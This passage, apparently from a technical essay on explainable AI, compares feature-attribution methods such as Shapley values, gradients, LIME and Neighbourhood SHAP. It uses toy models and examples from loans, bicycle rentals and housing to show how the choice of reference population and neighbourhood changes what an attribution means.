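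In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) agree that people explain by contrast but doubt that Shapley values supply the right contrast. The average prediction may not match any real case. If a model only ever outputs 0 or 1 and the average is 0.3, nobody expected 0.3, so it is strange to ask why the output was 1 rather than 0.3. Single-reference values fix this because each one compares the instance with a real data point, but averaging them mixes all the contrasts together, and people care about some much more than others.

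Their example is a species of beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was, so people prefer to cite the temperature. A Shapley value splits the credit among all three. But when this beetle is compared with one that has neither mutation and is at an ordinary temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. That ranking still agrees with what people prefer, so the example seems weaker than it first looks.

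Their point about action is stronger. In their example, a curved model much like the earlier one, a person at the peak gets a positive attribution and might conclude that a higher feature value would help, although any change would lower the score. Choosing a reference with a desirable outcome doesn't solve this in general, because the effect of moving one feature to its reference value, with everything else held fixed, is only one of the terms the Shapley value averages.

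Kumar and colleagues also cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who observed and surveyed data scientists and found that many misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with explanations from eight kinds of Shapley value or with none. One kind drew its references only from cases with particular model outputs, much as Merrick and Taly recommend. Across 3,735 reviews, none of the eight improved the participants' performance, but explanations made them more confident. The participants were judging risk, not explaining a refusal to an applicant, so the study doesn't directly test the contrastive defence. It does count against assuming that a better choice of population will improve people's decisions.

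### What one may conclude from an attribution

Someone who holds the population view can say that savings put the second applicant 10 points below the average applicant, and that the three attributions together account for his gap of 4 points. With marginal Shapley values, they can also infer from a non-zero attribution that the model uses the feature somewhere, since a feature it doesn't use would get zero. A feature the model does use can also get zero, because opposite contributions can cancel, as they nearly did for the hour in the bicycle model.

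Users cannot conclude from a Shapley value that the model used the feature for this particular prediction, or that raising the feature would move the output in the direction of the value's sign. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have claimed a one-unit increase in a feature would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong further assumptions. In the loan example, card debt has an attribution of +4 for the applicant without savings, but another $1,000 of debt would lower his score by 5 points. An attribution also doesn't reveal what makes people default, because it describes the lender's model and not the borrowers.

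### Reporting the reference

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. Authors should state the reference point or distribution and, for a distribution, how many samples they drew. They should also report the value function, the random seeds and uncertainty of any sampling, and the known failure modes that might apply. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the reference as a fault only if authors leave the reference unstated or present the resulting attribution as canonical.

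In their sample report for a credit-risk model, they name the training data as the reference, with 1,000 samples, and say there is no sampling error. That is true only if those 1,000 people are the population of interest. If they stand in for the whole training set, the choice of people adds error. With 100 reference points, Merrick and Taly got a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15 for the hour's attribution in their bicycle model; with the full test set it was 0.0 to 5.1. Some software condenses the reference data into a few cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the condensed data define a different target, so the result isn't just a rougher estimate of the same Shapley value.

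The proposed checklist calls for a study to state which reference it used, but doesn't explicitly call for the reason. A lender could comply by naming its past applicants as the reference, even if it had refused 85% of them.

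## The view that an attribution should describe the model near the instance

A better-chosen reference population would not much help the loan applicant without savings, who wants to know what would happen if he changed something. Another view of attribution holds that an explanation should answer this question by describing how the output changes when the inputs change slightly. On this view, two models that agree everywhere near an instance should get the same explanation there, however much they differ elsewhere.

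Marginal Shapley values don't meet this requirement. At $(3, 4)$, they differ between the models $x_1 \cdot x_2$ and $|x_1| \cdot x_2$, even though the two models are identical near that point.

### The gradient

The gradient meets this requirement because it lists the model's slopes at the instance, one per feature, and a slope depends only on outputs at points arbitrarily close to $x$. Both product models have slopes of 4 and 3 at $(3, 4)$. In the switching model, the slopes at an instance with negative $x_6$ are 1 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0 for every other feature.

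The applicant without savings gets −5 points per $1,000 of card debt and 0 for savings. If he acts on these numbers, he will pay off some debt, which is the right thing to do.

Slopes lack completeness because they don't add up to the prediction or to any difference between predictions. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) classes the gradient as a measure of output sensitivity, not as an attribution in the classical sense. Slopes also have units, so ranking points per dollar of debt against points per year of age requires first deciding how many dollars count as much as a year.

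A common complaint about gradients is saturation. The example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) is $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) compares the instance $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0. The feature is responsible for the whole rise in output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero. Both papers treat the zero gradient as a failure because the feature made a difference relative to the baseline. But this criticism assumes that an attribution should compare the instance with a baseline. Someone who asks only about small changes should accept zero, because moving from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the output.

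A more serious problem is that people who ask about "slight" changes rarely mean infinitesimal ones. Suppose the applicant has $9,900 in savings. Another $100 would earn him 20 points, but the slope for savings at $9,900 is still zero. Bankruptcy is a yes/no feature, so it cannot change slightly. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient methods also need access to the model's parameters (*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), which an outside auditor may not have.

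Gradients can also be noisy. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Neural networks seem to behave a bit like this. *SmoothGrad* (2017) plots the slopes of an image classifier along a very short line segment and finds that they fluctuate strongly. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter a gradient-based explanation without changing the prediction.

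SmoothGrad addresses this by averaging the gradient over random Gaussian perturbations of the input. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the average slope of the function above is almost exactly 1. But someone has to choose the standard deviation, and the explanation describes a neighbourhood instead of a point.

### Fitting a simple model near the instance

A local surrogate starts from a neighbourhood. One draws points $z_i$ near the instance, runs the model on each, gives nearer points more weight, and fits a linear model by weighted least squares:

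$$\min_{b_0,\,b}\ \sum_i e^{-\|z_i - x\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z_i) - b_0 - b^\top z_i\big)^2$$

The coefficients $b$ are the explanation. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. The method doesn't require the model's parameters or a smooth output, so it works for trees and for models that one can only query.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show in *GLIME* that when a surrogate is fitted to equally weighted points from a Gaussian centred on $x$, its coefficients are the SmoothGrad average. As the Gaussian narrows, these coefficients approach the gradient at $x$.

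The best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It had more than 21,000 citations by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). Its standard version for tabular data works quite differently from the recipe above, although people usually describe LIME as following that recipe.

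### What LIME does with tabular data

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default implementation, which works as follows:

1. Cut each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data.
2. To make a sample, pick one of the four bins at random for each feature, then draw a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin.
3. For each feature, record a 1 if the sample is in the same bin as the instance and a 0 if it isn't.
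4. Give the sample the weight $e^{-m/2\sigma^2}$, where $m$ is the number of features whose bins don't match.
5. Fit a linear model to the ones and zeros and report its coefficients.

So the samples come from the whole range of the data, and their weights depend on how many bins match, not on distance. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give an example with the instance $(1, 1, 1)$. The point $(1, 1, 10000)$ gets more weight than $(1, 2, 2)$ because it matches the instance in two features instead of one, although it is 9,999 units away and $(1, 2, 2)$ is 1.4 units away. With the default bandwidth that Garreau and von Luxburg give, $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, the weights are 0.80 and 0.64.

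These weights hardly discount anything. A sample that matches the instance in no feature at all still has a weight of 0.51, whatever the number of features. (Other authors put the default bandwidth at $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which would make it 0.41.)

Garreau and von Luxburg derive the limits of LIME's coefficients as the number of samples grows. Two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. For a linear model, a feature's coefficient is its slope times the difference between the average value in the instance's bin and the average over the other bins. This is a coarse version of the Shapley formula $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, so tabular LIME depends on distance from the mean in the same way. A 90-year-old will generally get a larger coefficient for age than a 52-year-old.

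Its coefficients, unlike Shapley values, also depend on the number of bins. Suppose the data are evenly spread and the instance lies in the middle. With five bins, the instance's own bin has the same average as the other four together, so every coefficient is close to zero, however steep the model. With four bins, the coefficients are no longer close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a linear model with ten features.

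Their results apply to the switching model at the instance $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.5)$, where only $X_1$ and $X_2$ affect the prediction.

| Feature | Gradient | Marginal Shapley value | Tabular LIME, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1 | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| $X_3$, $X_4$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| $X_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | −0.45 | −0.02 |

LIME makes the same ranking error as the Shapley value, and for the same reason: about half of its samples land on the other side of the switch. It also attributes almost nothing to the switch itself.

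Amoukou and Brunel also ran LIME on this model, but they set the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_3$ to zero, so the model never used either feature. They reported non-zero scores for both. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives unused features a score of zero apart from sampling noise, so these scores are probably noise. $X_4$, which kept a coefficient of 5 on the far side of the switch, would have been a better test.

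Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME can give a feature a large positive coefficient where the model is flat, if the model has a bump elsewhere that lines up with the instance along that feature. They think such alignments matter less when there are many features.

Users can turn the binning off. The software then fits a line to the actual feature values and weights samples by distance, though it still draws them from the whole dataset.

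### Choosing the neighbourhood

Distance weights alone don't guarantee a local explanation. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) test distance-weighted LIME on a standard toy dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest to tell the crescents apart and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points in different places. The fitted boundaries all had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in a different direction near each point. LIME's boundaries also matched the forest less well near the instance than over a wide area. Laugel and colleagues conclude that features with a global influence can hide those that matter only locally.

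Narrowing LIME's bandwidth helped only partly, because an instance well inside one class may have no points of the other class nearby, in which case a narrow fit has no boundary to approximate. Laugel and colleagues instead search outwards from the instance until the predicted class changes, then sample evenly around that point. On data about credit-card defaults, this raised the surrogate's agreement with the model near the instance from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while narrowing the bandwidth raised it only to 0.70.

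But the new method's coefficients describe the model around the nearest point where the decision flips, which may be some way from the instance. This suits an applicant who wants the decision reversed, but would not suit someone asking how a risk estimate responds to a small measurement error.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, think this problem affects the whole field. They compare six methods meant to explain a prediction with a surrogate, and find that these query the model in very different places for the same instance. One uses a genetic algorithm to explore the decision boundary, and another first projects the data onto fewer dimensions. The developers seldom state which question the resulting explanation is meant to answer, so when LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations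 for one person in a census dataset, there was no way to decide between them.

Researchers disagree about how LIME draws its samples. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe them as coming from a Gaussian centred on the instance, Laugel and colleagues describe a Gaussian centred on the data, and Garreau and von Luxburg say the samples are drawn from bins. Attribution methods also often disagree with each other in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

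The size of the neighbourhood can matter as much as its location. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) fitted surrogates to one instance within circles of different radii. The coefficient of one feature was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Amoukou and Brunel also found sign changes on real data. They trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 German credit records and computed LIME coefficients for the rest. When they halved the bandwidth, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

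### Stability and locality in recent work

Knab and colleagues' 2025 survey covers nearly 50 variants of LIME. It separates locality (whether the samples represent the model near the instance) from fidelity (whether the surrogate matches the model) and stability (whether repeated runs agree). It classifies 20 variants as addressing stability and only 11 as addressing locality. About half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to know which is best.

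LIME's explanations can be severely unstable. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on the same image with 16,384 samples each time, and the two explanations had an overlap score below 0.4 out of 1. For images, LIME switches patches on and off at random, so a typical sample is missing half of its patches. With 20 patches and the default bandwidth, such a sample has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Almost all samples therefore have a negligible effect on the fit, and LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates. Tan and colleagues propose drawing samples near the instance instead of drawing distant ones and then discounting them.

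But a stable explanation need not be local. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, repeats each explanation ten times and takes close agreement as a sign that the surrogate's linear approximation works well. Agreement doesn't show this, because with enough samples tabular LIME settles on the numbers in the table above, including 0.49 for two features that have no effect on the prediction. The less stable cases may be more informative. LIME varied more for buildings near the boundary between two building types, where a neural network's behaviour could plausibly change.

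*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also scores explanations on regularity, which is high if similar real inputs get similar explanations. Regularity is usually desirable, but in the switching model two neighbours on opposite sides of the switch should get completely different explanations, and a method that did this would get a lower regularity score.

Fidelity near the instance is closer to what this view requires. *ABLE* (2025) defines it as how accurately the surrogate captures the model immediately around the instance. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports lower error than LIME on every dataset tested, using a nonlinear surrogate and samples from a ball around the instance. However, a nonlinear surrogate doesn't have a single slope per feature, so it loses some of the simplicity that made surrogates attractive.

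### The case against surrogates

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues argue that a surrogate lets users see the model only indirectly. Someone has to choose the surrogate's form, and every statement about the model is then a statement about that choice. A surrogate that is accurate everywhere should be used in place of the model, and there is little reason to trust one if it isn't faithful near the instance.

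The applicant with $9,900 in savings shows how an imposed form, such as a straight line, can fail to describe a jump. He gains nothing until he adds $100, and then he gains 20 points. A straight line fitted to evenly spread samples within $50 of his savings has a slope of zero. The slope is 2.9 points per $100 for samples within $500, and about 0.75 for samples within $2,000.

Near a boundary, a surrogate also mixes the behaviour on the two sides. For example, if we fit a surrogate to the switching model at $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.05)$ and sample each feature uniformly within 0.1 of its value, a quarter of the samples cross the switch. The fitted coefficients are therefore 0.75 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.25 for $X_3$ and $X_4$, which happen to be the average slopes that the marginal Shapley value uses. The coefficient of $X_6$ is about 10, although changing $X_6$ alone can never move the output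 by more than 1.8.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the output is $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. When $x_2 = 2$ and $x_1$ is between −0.4 and 0, a local linear fit gives $x_1$ a positive value, which they call misleading.

Defenders of surrogates have a good response to this last example. Raising $x_1$ from −0.1 to 0.1 increases the output from −4 to 8, so a positive slope is the right answer for anyone who could make that change. The slope misleads only a reader who interprets it as a contribution and concludes that the negative $x_1$ raised this prediction.

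Supporters of this view can also point out that the mixing disappears once the neighbourhood stays on one side of the switch. In the switching model, sampling within 0.05 of the instance gives exactly 1, 1 and four zeros, and so does any wider neighbourhood that doesn't cross the switch. The marginal Shapley value of $X_3$, by contrast, is 0.25 however far away the switch is. The faults of tabular LIME come from its bins and its samples, and one can replace both and still use a surrogate.

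Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' dilemma leaves out the case surrogates are meant for, in which a simple model is accurate only near the instance. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region the surrogate has to fit. A smaller region allows a simpler or more accurate surrogate. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of radii and showing the user how the coefficients and accuracy change, instead of looking for one correct radius.

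One can also measure the surrogate's error by comparing its output with the model's on fresh points. This is an advantage, but the usual score is a weak safeguard. In the savings example, the line fitted within $500 explains 72% of the variation in the model's output, and few users would guess from that figure that the slope is wrong for every amount he might actually save.

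## The view that Shapley values should use a local reference distribution

Some researchers keep the Shapley formula and change only the reference distribution, comparing the instance with similar data points instead of the whole population. They keep the formula because it avoids the problems of surrogates, which impose a form on the model, and of gradients, which don't add up to a difference between predictions.

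The lending cases show why a local reference distribution is appealing. The salaried applicant's 5 points for business turnover came from a comparison with a self-employed person, so they nearly disappear if almost all the reference points are salaried. The attributions still sum to a difference in predictions, but now between this applicant and similar ones.

### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call their version Neighbourhood SHAP. They start with the reference points $r_1, \dots, r_L$ that ordinary SHAP would use and weight each one by its distance from the instance:

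$$w_i = e^{-\|r_i - x\|^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad \hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, r_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A point one bandwidth away has a weight of 0.37, and a point three bandwidths away has a weight of 0.0001. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into proportions, which is why the estimator is called self-normalised. The Shapley formula then uses $\hat v$ as it would any other value function.

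In their experiments, they standardise numerical features and count a mismatch in a categorical feature as a distance of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.5, a self-employed reference point therefore gets about 2% of the weight of an otherwise identical salaried one.

This weighted average is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, introduced in 1964, which estimates a curve at one point by averaging nearby observations. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that it is also a form of importance sampling, which reweights draws from the whole dataset to replace draws from the neighbourhood. The estimate approaches the right answer as the number of reference points grows. It can be biased when there are few of them, although Ghalebikesabi and colleagues called it unbiased in a preprint.

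Trying another bandwidth takes little extra compute, because most of the compute goes into running the model on the mixed inputs $(x_S, r_{i,\bar S})$, and those outputs don't depend on $\sigma$. With 1,000 coalitions and 100 reference points, one runs the model 100,000 times, stores the results and reweights them for any bandwidth. A method that draws new points from a Gaussian around the instance needs another 100,000 runs for each new bandwidth.

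One can store even less by using single-reference Shapley values. The marginal Shapley value is their plain average, and the local one is their weighted average:

$$\phi_j^{\text{local}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi_j(x, r_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With ten features and 100 reference points, 1,000 stored numbers are enough to compute the attributions at every bandwidth. A very large bandwidth gives the marginal Shapley values, and all the attributions approach zero as the bandwidth approaches zero.

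### A model with a step

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues motivate the method with the step model from the discussion of surrogates, which outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. The features are independent and standard normal. The instance has $x_2 = 2$, so the output is 8 if $x_1$ is positive and −4 otherwise.

For an instance on the positive side, the average output is 0.5 with nothing known, 2 with either feature known, and 8 with both known. The marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of $2 - 0.5$ and $8 - 2$, which is 3.75. On the negative side, the value is −3.75. Neither value depends on how far $x_1$ is from the step, because the calculation uses only which side $x_1$ is on.

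With a local reference, the attribution of $x_1$ depends on its distance from the step. Weighting standard normal data around $x$ gives a narrower normal distribution with mean $2x/(2+\sigma^2)$ and variance $\sigma^2/(2+\sigma^2)$. If $c$ is the share of the weight that lies across the step and $q$ is the local average of $X_2^2$, the attribution of $x_1$ is $1.5\,c\,(4+q)$ on the positive side. In the marginal case, $c = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. With a bandwidth of $\sigma = 0.5$, $q$ is 3.27 and $c$ depends on $x_1$.

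| $x_1$ | Share of weight across the step | Local attribution of $x_1$ | Marginal attribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 5.34 | 3.75 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 4.31 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.99 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.04 | 3.75 |
| 2 | less than 0.001% | 0.00 | 3.75 |

Close to the step, the local attribution is larger than the marginal one. Crossing the step changes the output by $3x_2^2$, which is 12 for this instance but 3 on average in the population. The neighbours have $x_2$ near 2, so the step is large for them too.

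Near the step, the method also handles $x_2$ better than a linear surrogate does. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that a surrogate gives $x_2$ a positive value when $x_1$ is between −0.4 and 0, although moving $x_2$ further above zero lowers the output there. With a local reference and $x_1 = -0.1$, the attribution of $x_2$ is −0.30. The negative sign comes entirely from the coalition in which $x_1$ is known, where no draw can cross the step.

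### What a local Shapley value measures

With one feature, the local attribution is $f(x)$ minus the average output under the local reference. If the model is smooth and the neighbourhood is small, one can replace $f$ with its quadratic approximation around $x$. Writing $X^*$ for a draw from the local reference and $m$ for its mean,

$$\phi^{\text{local}} \approx -f'(x)\,(m - x) \;-\; \tfrac12 f''(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X^* - x)^2\big]$$

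The slope affects the attribution only through its product with the distance between the instance and the average neighbour. The rest of the attribution comes from curvature, which contributes even if the neighbours are perfectly balanced around the instance.

The formula is exact for the earlier curved model, $f(x) = 2x - x^2/2$ with standard normal data. At $x = 3$ and a bandwidth of 0.5, the local mean is 2.67. The slope is −1, so the slope term is −0.33. The curvature term adds 0.11, for a total of −0.22, whereas the marginal value is +2.

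| $x$ | Slope | Local mean | Local attribution | Marginal attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −0.89 | −0.27 | −2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2.67 | −0.22 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 3.56 | −0.73 | 0.5 |

The local values do separate the instances at 1 and 3, which have the same marginal value. But the instances at −1 and 3 both get negative local values, even though their slopes have opposite signs. Most neighbours of the instance at 3 have smaller feature values, on a falling curve, while most neighbours of the instance at −1 have larger ones, on a rising curve. The neighbours have higher outputs in both cases, and the attribution reflects only that. A user would have to know on which side the neighbours lie to infer a direction from it, and even then the curvature term could mislead them.

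At $x = 0$ the slope is 2, but the slope term vanishes because the local mean equals the instance. The attribution of 0.06 therefore comes entirely from curvature.

A smaller bandwidth doesn't fix this. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $m - x$ approaches $\sigma^2/2$ times the relative slope of the data density, $p'(x)/p(x)$, and the average squared distance approaches $\sigma^2/2$. Both terms therefore shrink at the same rate. Dividing the attribution by $\sigma^2/2$ leaves

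$$-f'(x)\,\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} - \tfrac12 f''(x)$$

in the limit, which still depends on the data density. In the curved model this equals −2.5 both at −1, where the slope is 3, and at 3, where the slope is −1.

Distance from the mean can also survive the move to a local reference. For a linear model with independent standard normal features, the local attribution is

$$\phi_j^{\text{local}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}\,w_j x_j$$

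where $w_j$ is the model's coefficient for feature $j$. This is the marginal Shapley value multiplied by a constant, which is 1/9 at a bandwidth of 0.5. A feature four standard deviations from its mean still gets four times the attribution it would get at one. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues usually divide attributions by their standard deviation across features before comparing methods, and in this case the division would make the local and marginal attributions identical.

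When the data are evenly spread, the local mean of a feature almost equals the instance's own value, unless the instance is near the edge of the data. The six features of the switching model are uniform between −1 and 1. At the instance $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.5)$, a local reference with a bandwidth of 0.2 has only 0.02% of its weight on the other side of the switch.

| Feature | Gradient | Marginal Shapley value | Local Shapley value, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
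|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1 | 0.075 | 0.0000000001 |
| $X_3$, $X_4$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00001 |
| $X_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | −0.45 | −0.0003 |

The credit for $X_3$ and $X_4$ has almost disappeared, as supporters of local references would want, but so has the credit for $X_1$ and $X_2$, which the model uses to compute this prediction. The unused features still rank above the used ones, although with a realistic number of samples the noise would be much larger than any of these values.

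I think the method correctly divides the difference between this instance's prediction and those of its neighbours. The predictions are nearly the same, so there is hardly anything to divide. But a local reference can't be relied on to show which features the model is using near the instance.

### Sign reversals in bicycle and housing data

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report two cases in which the sign of an attribution changes as the bandwidth shrinks. In the first, a model predicts bicycle rentals for an instance with a normalised temperature of 0.82, above the median of 0.50. The marginal Shapley value for temperature is positive because people generally rent more bicycles in warm weather. At small bandwidths the value is negative, which means that the extra heat lowers the prediction relative to other hot periods.

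They check this against the data. Temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 overall, but −0.08 among observations within 0.05 of this temperature. The agreement is reassuring, although −0.08 is a weak correlation, and it describes the data and not the model. (The main paper describes an XGBoost model of daily rentals, while the supplement by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describes a LightGBM model of hourly ones.)

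The second case is a model of house prices in Boston. The instance is a dwelling in an area where 18.76% of residents belong to what the dataset calls the "lower status" population. This feature has a negative marginal Shapley value and a positive local one. Its correlation with price is −0.76 across all dwellings and +0.15 among those within one percentage point of this dwelling's figure.

This second check is less convincing. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.15 from zero at the 5% level takes about 170 observations. The dataset has only 506 dwellings, and a third of them are unlikely to fall in such a narrow band. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also computed these attributions with just 102 reference points, so a small neighbourhood may contain very few of them.

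Neither reversal means that one of the two values is wrong. A hot day can raise predicted rentals compared with an average day and lower them compared with other hot days. Someone who sees only the marginal value would miss the second fact, which is a good reason to plot attributions against the bandwidth.

### Splitting the marginal value in two

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues define Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP as the marginal Shapley value minus the local one. In the step model at $x_1 = 1$, the local value is 0.04 and Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP is 3.71, so nearly all of the marginal value comes from comparisons with distant data.

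The split is easy to interpret for an additive model. Suppose again that each year of age adds half a point of risk and the average age is 50. If the local reference for a 90-year-old has an average age of 88, the local attribution of age is 1 and the remainder is 19. The person is 1 point riskier than similar people, who are 19 points riskier than the population average.

Their other proposal, Smoothed SHAP, keeps the population as the reference and averages the marginal Shapley values of instances near $x$. With the same weights, it gives the 90-year-old an attribution of 19, the average for the neighbours. In models with interactions, a feature's Smoothed SHAP value can differ from the remainder for that feature.

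Smoothed SHAP is useful when the inputs are uncertain. A person's weight varies during the day, and scales can be inaccurate, so an attribution averaged over plausible weights may be more informative than one for an exact weight. Smoothed SHAP can also expose unstable attributions. In a model of income, one person had a positive marginal value for age and a negative one for education, but the averages over similar people had the opposite signs. This person had a high income, although the model had given them a 9% chance of having one.

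### Whether the Shapley properties survive

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues argue that Neighbourhood SHAP keeps all the Shapley properties, since these hold for any value function and the method changes only the value function. This is correct, but the null-player property guarantees zero credit only to a feature that never changes the value function. A feature that the model ignores can still change it and so get credit, depending on a detail of the weights.

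Their main paper measures distance over the unknown features only, so a reference point's weight changes with the coalition. The KernelSHAP formula in their supplement gives each reference point a single weight, based on all the features. With this kernel and enough data, the two versions agree when features are independent, because the weights then factor into one part per feature. They can disagree when features are correlated.

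An example with a duplicated feature shows the difference. Let the model be $f = x_1$, and let $x_2$ be a copy of $x_1$ that the model does not use. Half the data points are $(0, 0)$ and half are $(1, 1)$. The instance is $(1, 1)$ and the bandwidth is 1.

| Known features | Value with weights that depend on the coalition | Value with one weight per reference point |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 | 0.88 |
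| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When no feature is known, the point $(0, 0)$ differs from the instance in two features and has a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.14$. If $x_2$ is known and the weights depend on the coalition, only the difference in $x_1$ counts, so the weight rises to $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and the average output falls from 0.88 to 0.73. As a result, $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of −0.07 even though the model never uses it, and $x_1$ gets 0.19.

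With one weight per reference point, $x_2$ gets zero and $x_1$ gets 0.12. Any feature that the model ignores gets zero under this weighting, because the local attribution is a weighted average of single-reference values, which are all zero for such a feature.

A single weight also handles locally unused features. A mixed input takes each feature from either the instance or the reference point, so it is never further from the instance than the reference point is. If the model ignores a feature within some radius of the instance, every reference point inside that radius gives the feature zero credit. Points outside can still give it some credit. Exponential weights make that credit small, and weights that drop to zero at the radius would remove it.

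*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, a 2019 paper, deliberately defines a reference that changes with the coalition. In cohort Shapley, a coalition's value is the average prediction for people who resemble the target on the known features. The cohort begins as the whole dataset and narrows as more features become known, so the attributions still explain a difference from the population average. The method uses only real people and never combines feature values from different people. But in the duplicate example it gives $x_2$ an attribution of 1/4, just as conditional Shapley values do.

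### Mixed inputs that resemble real data

A second advantage of local references is that they usually produce more realistic inputs. Computing marginal Shapley values requires the model's output for mixtures of different people's features, such as a six-year-old with an adult's weight, and mixtures of similar people are usually more plausible. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data that form a ring. Mixing the coordinates of two distant points often gives a point well off the ring, while mixing those of two close neighbours gives a point near it.

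They also trained classifiers to distinguish real data from mixed inputs, and the classifiers did much worse when the reference points were local. This matters because someone can exploit unrealistic inputs to hide what a model does. In one test, a model predicted reoffending from race alone on inputs that looked real, and used an irrelevant column on inputs that didn't. KernelSHAP gave some of the credit to the irrelevant column. Neighbourhood SHAP, with a bandwidth of 0.5, gave that column none and race a larger share. The test covered only ten people.

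A mixture of nearby points can still be impossible. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, describe a loan model that takes both age and life stage as inputs, where age determines life stage. KernelSHAP mixes an applicant aged 35 with the life stage "older", which can't occur, and ranks life stage as the most important feature, at 0.23. When they allow only valid combinations, life stage gets zero and age ranks first. A local reference could still produce an impossible mixture if two people of similar ages fell on either side of a life-stage boundary. Lee and colleagues say their constraints can be added to any reference distribution, which would include a local one.

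### Choosing a few comparable cases

Some researchers select similar reference points instead of weighting the whole dataset. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) uses a single reference point, an approach based on how estate agents value a home. The agents take a comparable home that sold recently and adjust its price for the differences.

They give the example of a house with 1,360 square feet. Marginal Shapley values attribute −$97,000 to its size and conditional ones −$316,000, but the owner can't tell from either figure what size the house is being compared with. If the reference is a single comparable home, the owner can see both sizes. Any feature that is the same in both homes gets zero, and if only one feature differs, it gets the entire difference in predicted price. Swapping the two homes reverses the sign of every attribution.

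Xu and colleagues' claim that conditioning on important features eliminates complex interactions is too strong, since two features that differ between the homes can still interact. Using a single reference point also makes the explanation depend heavily on which home one picks. They allow one to pick it using either a general similarity measure or expert criteria, such as location and date of sale, and the two could well select different homes.

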